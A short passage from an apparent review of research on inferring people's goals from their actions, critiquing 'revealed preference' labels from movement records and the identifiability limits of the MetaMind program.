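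The network learned from simulations that supplied the true goals. Real records of people's movements don't include goals, so Doering and colleagues suggest treating a visited destination as a "revealed preference". This seems reasonable for restaurants, but someone who goes to a hospital every week for treatment probably doesn't enjoy hospitals. A network trained on such labels could learn to mistake a means for a goal, and it would still score well on any test that used the same kind of labels.

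In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that several combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Their program learns to infer its own goals from its own actions, then applies this to others. To reduce the ambiguity, it checks whether the inferred goals and beliefs would lead to the observed actions. This check rules out some explanations, but a cook who wants dinner and a cook who wants both dinner and smoke would each fry fish, so both explanations pass. The researchers also give a proof that their method can identify goals, but it applies only to goals that lead to different behaviour, so it doesn't cover the cook whose only options are frying and doing nothing.
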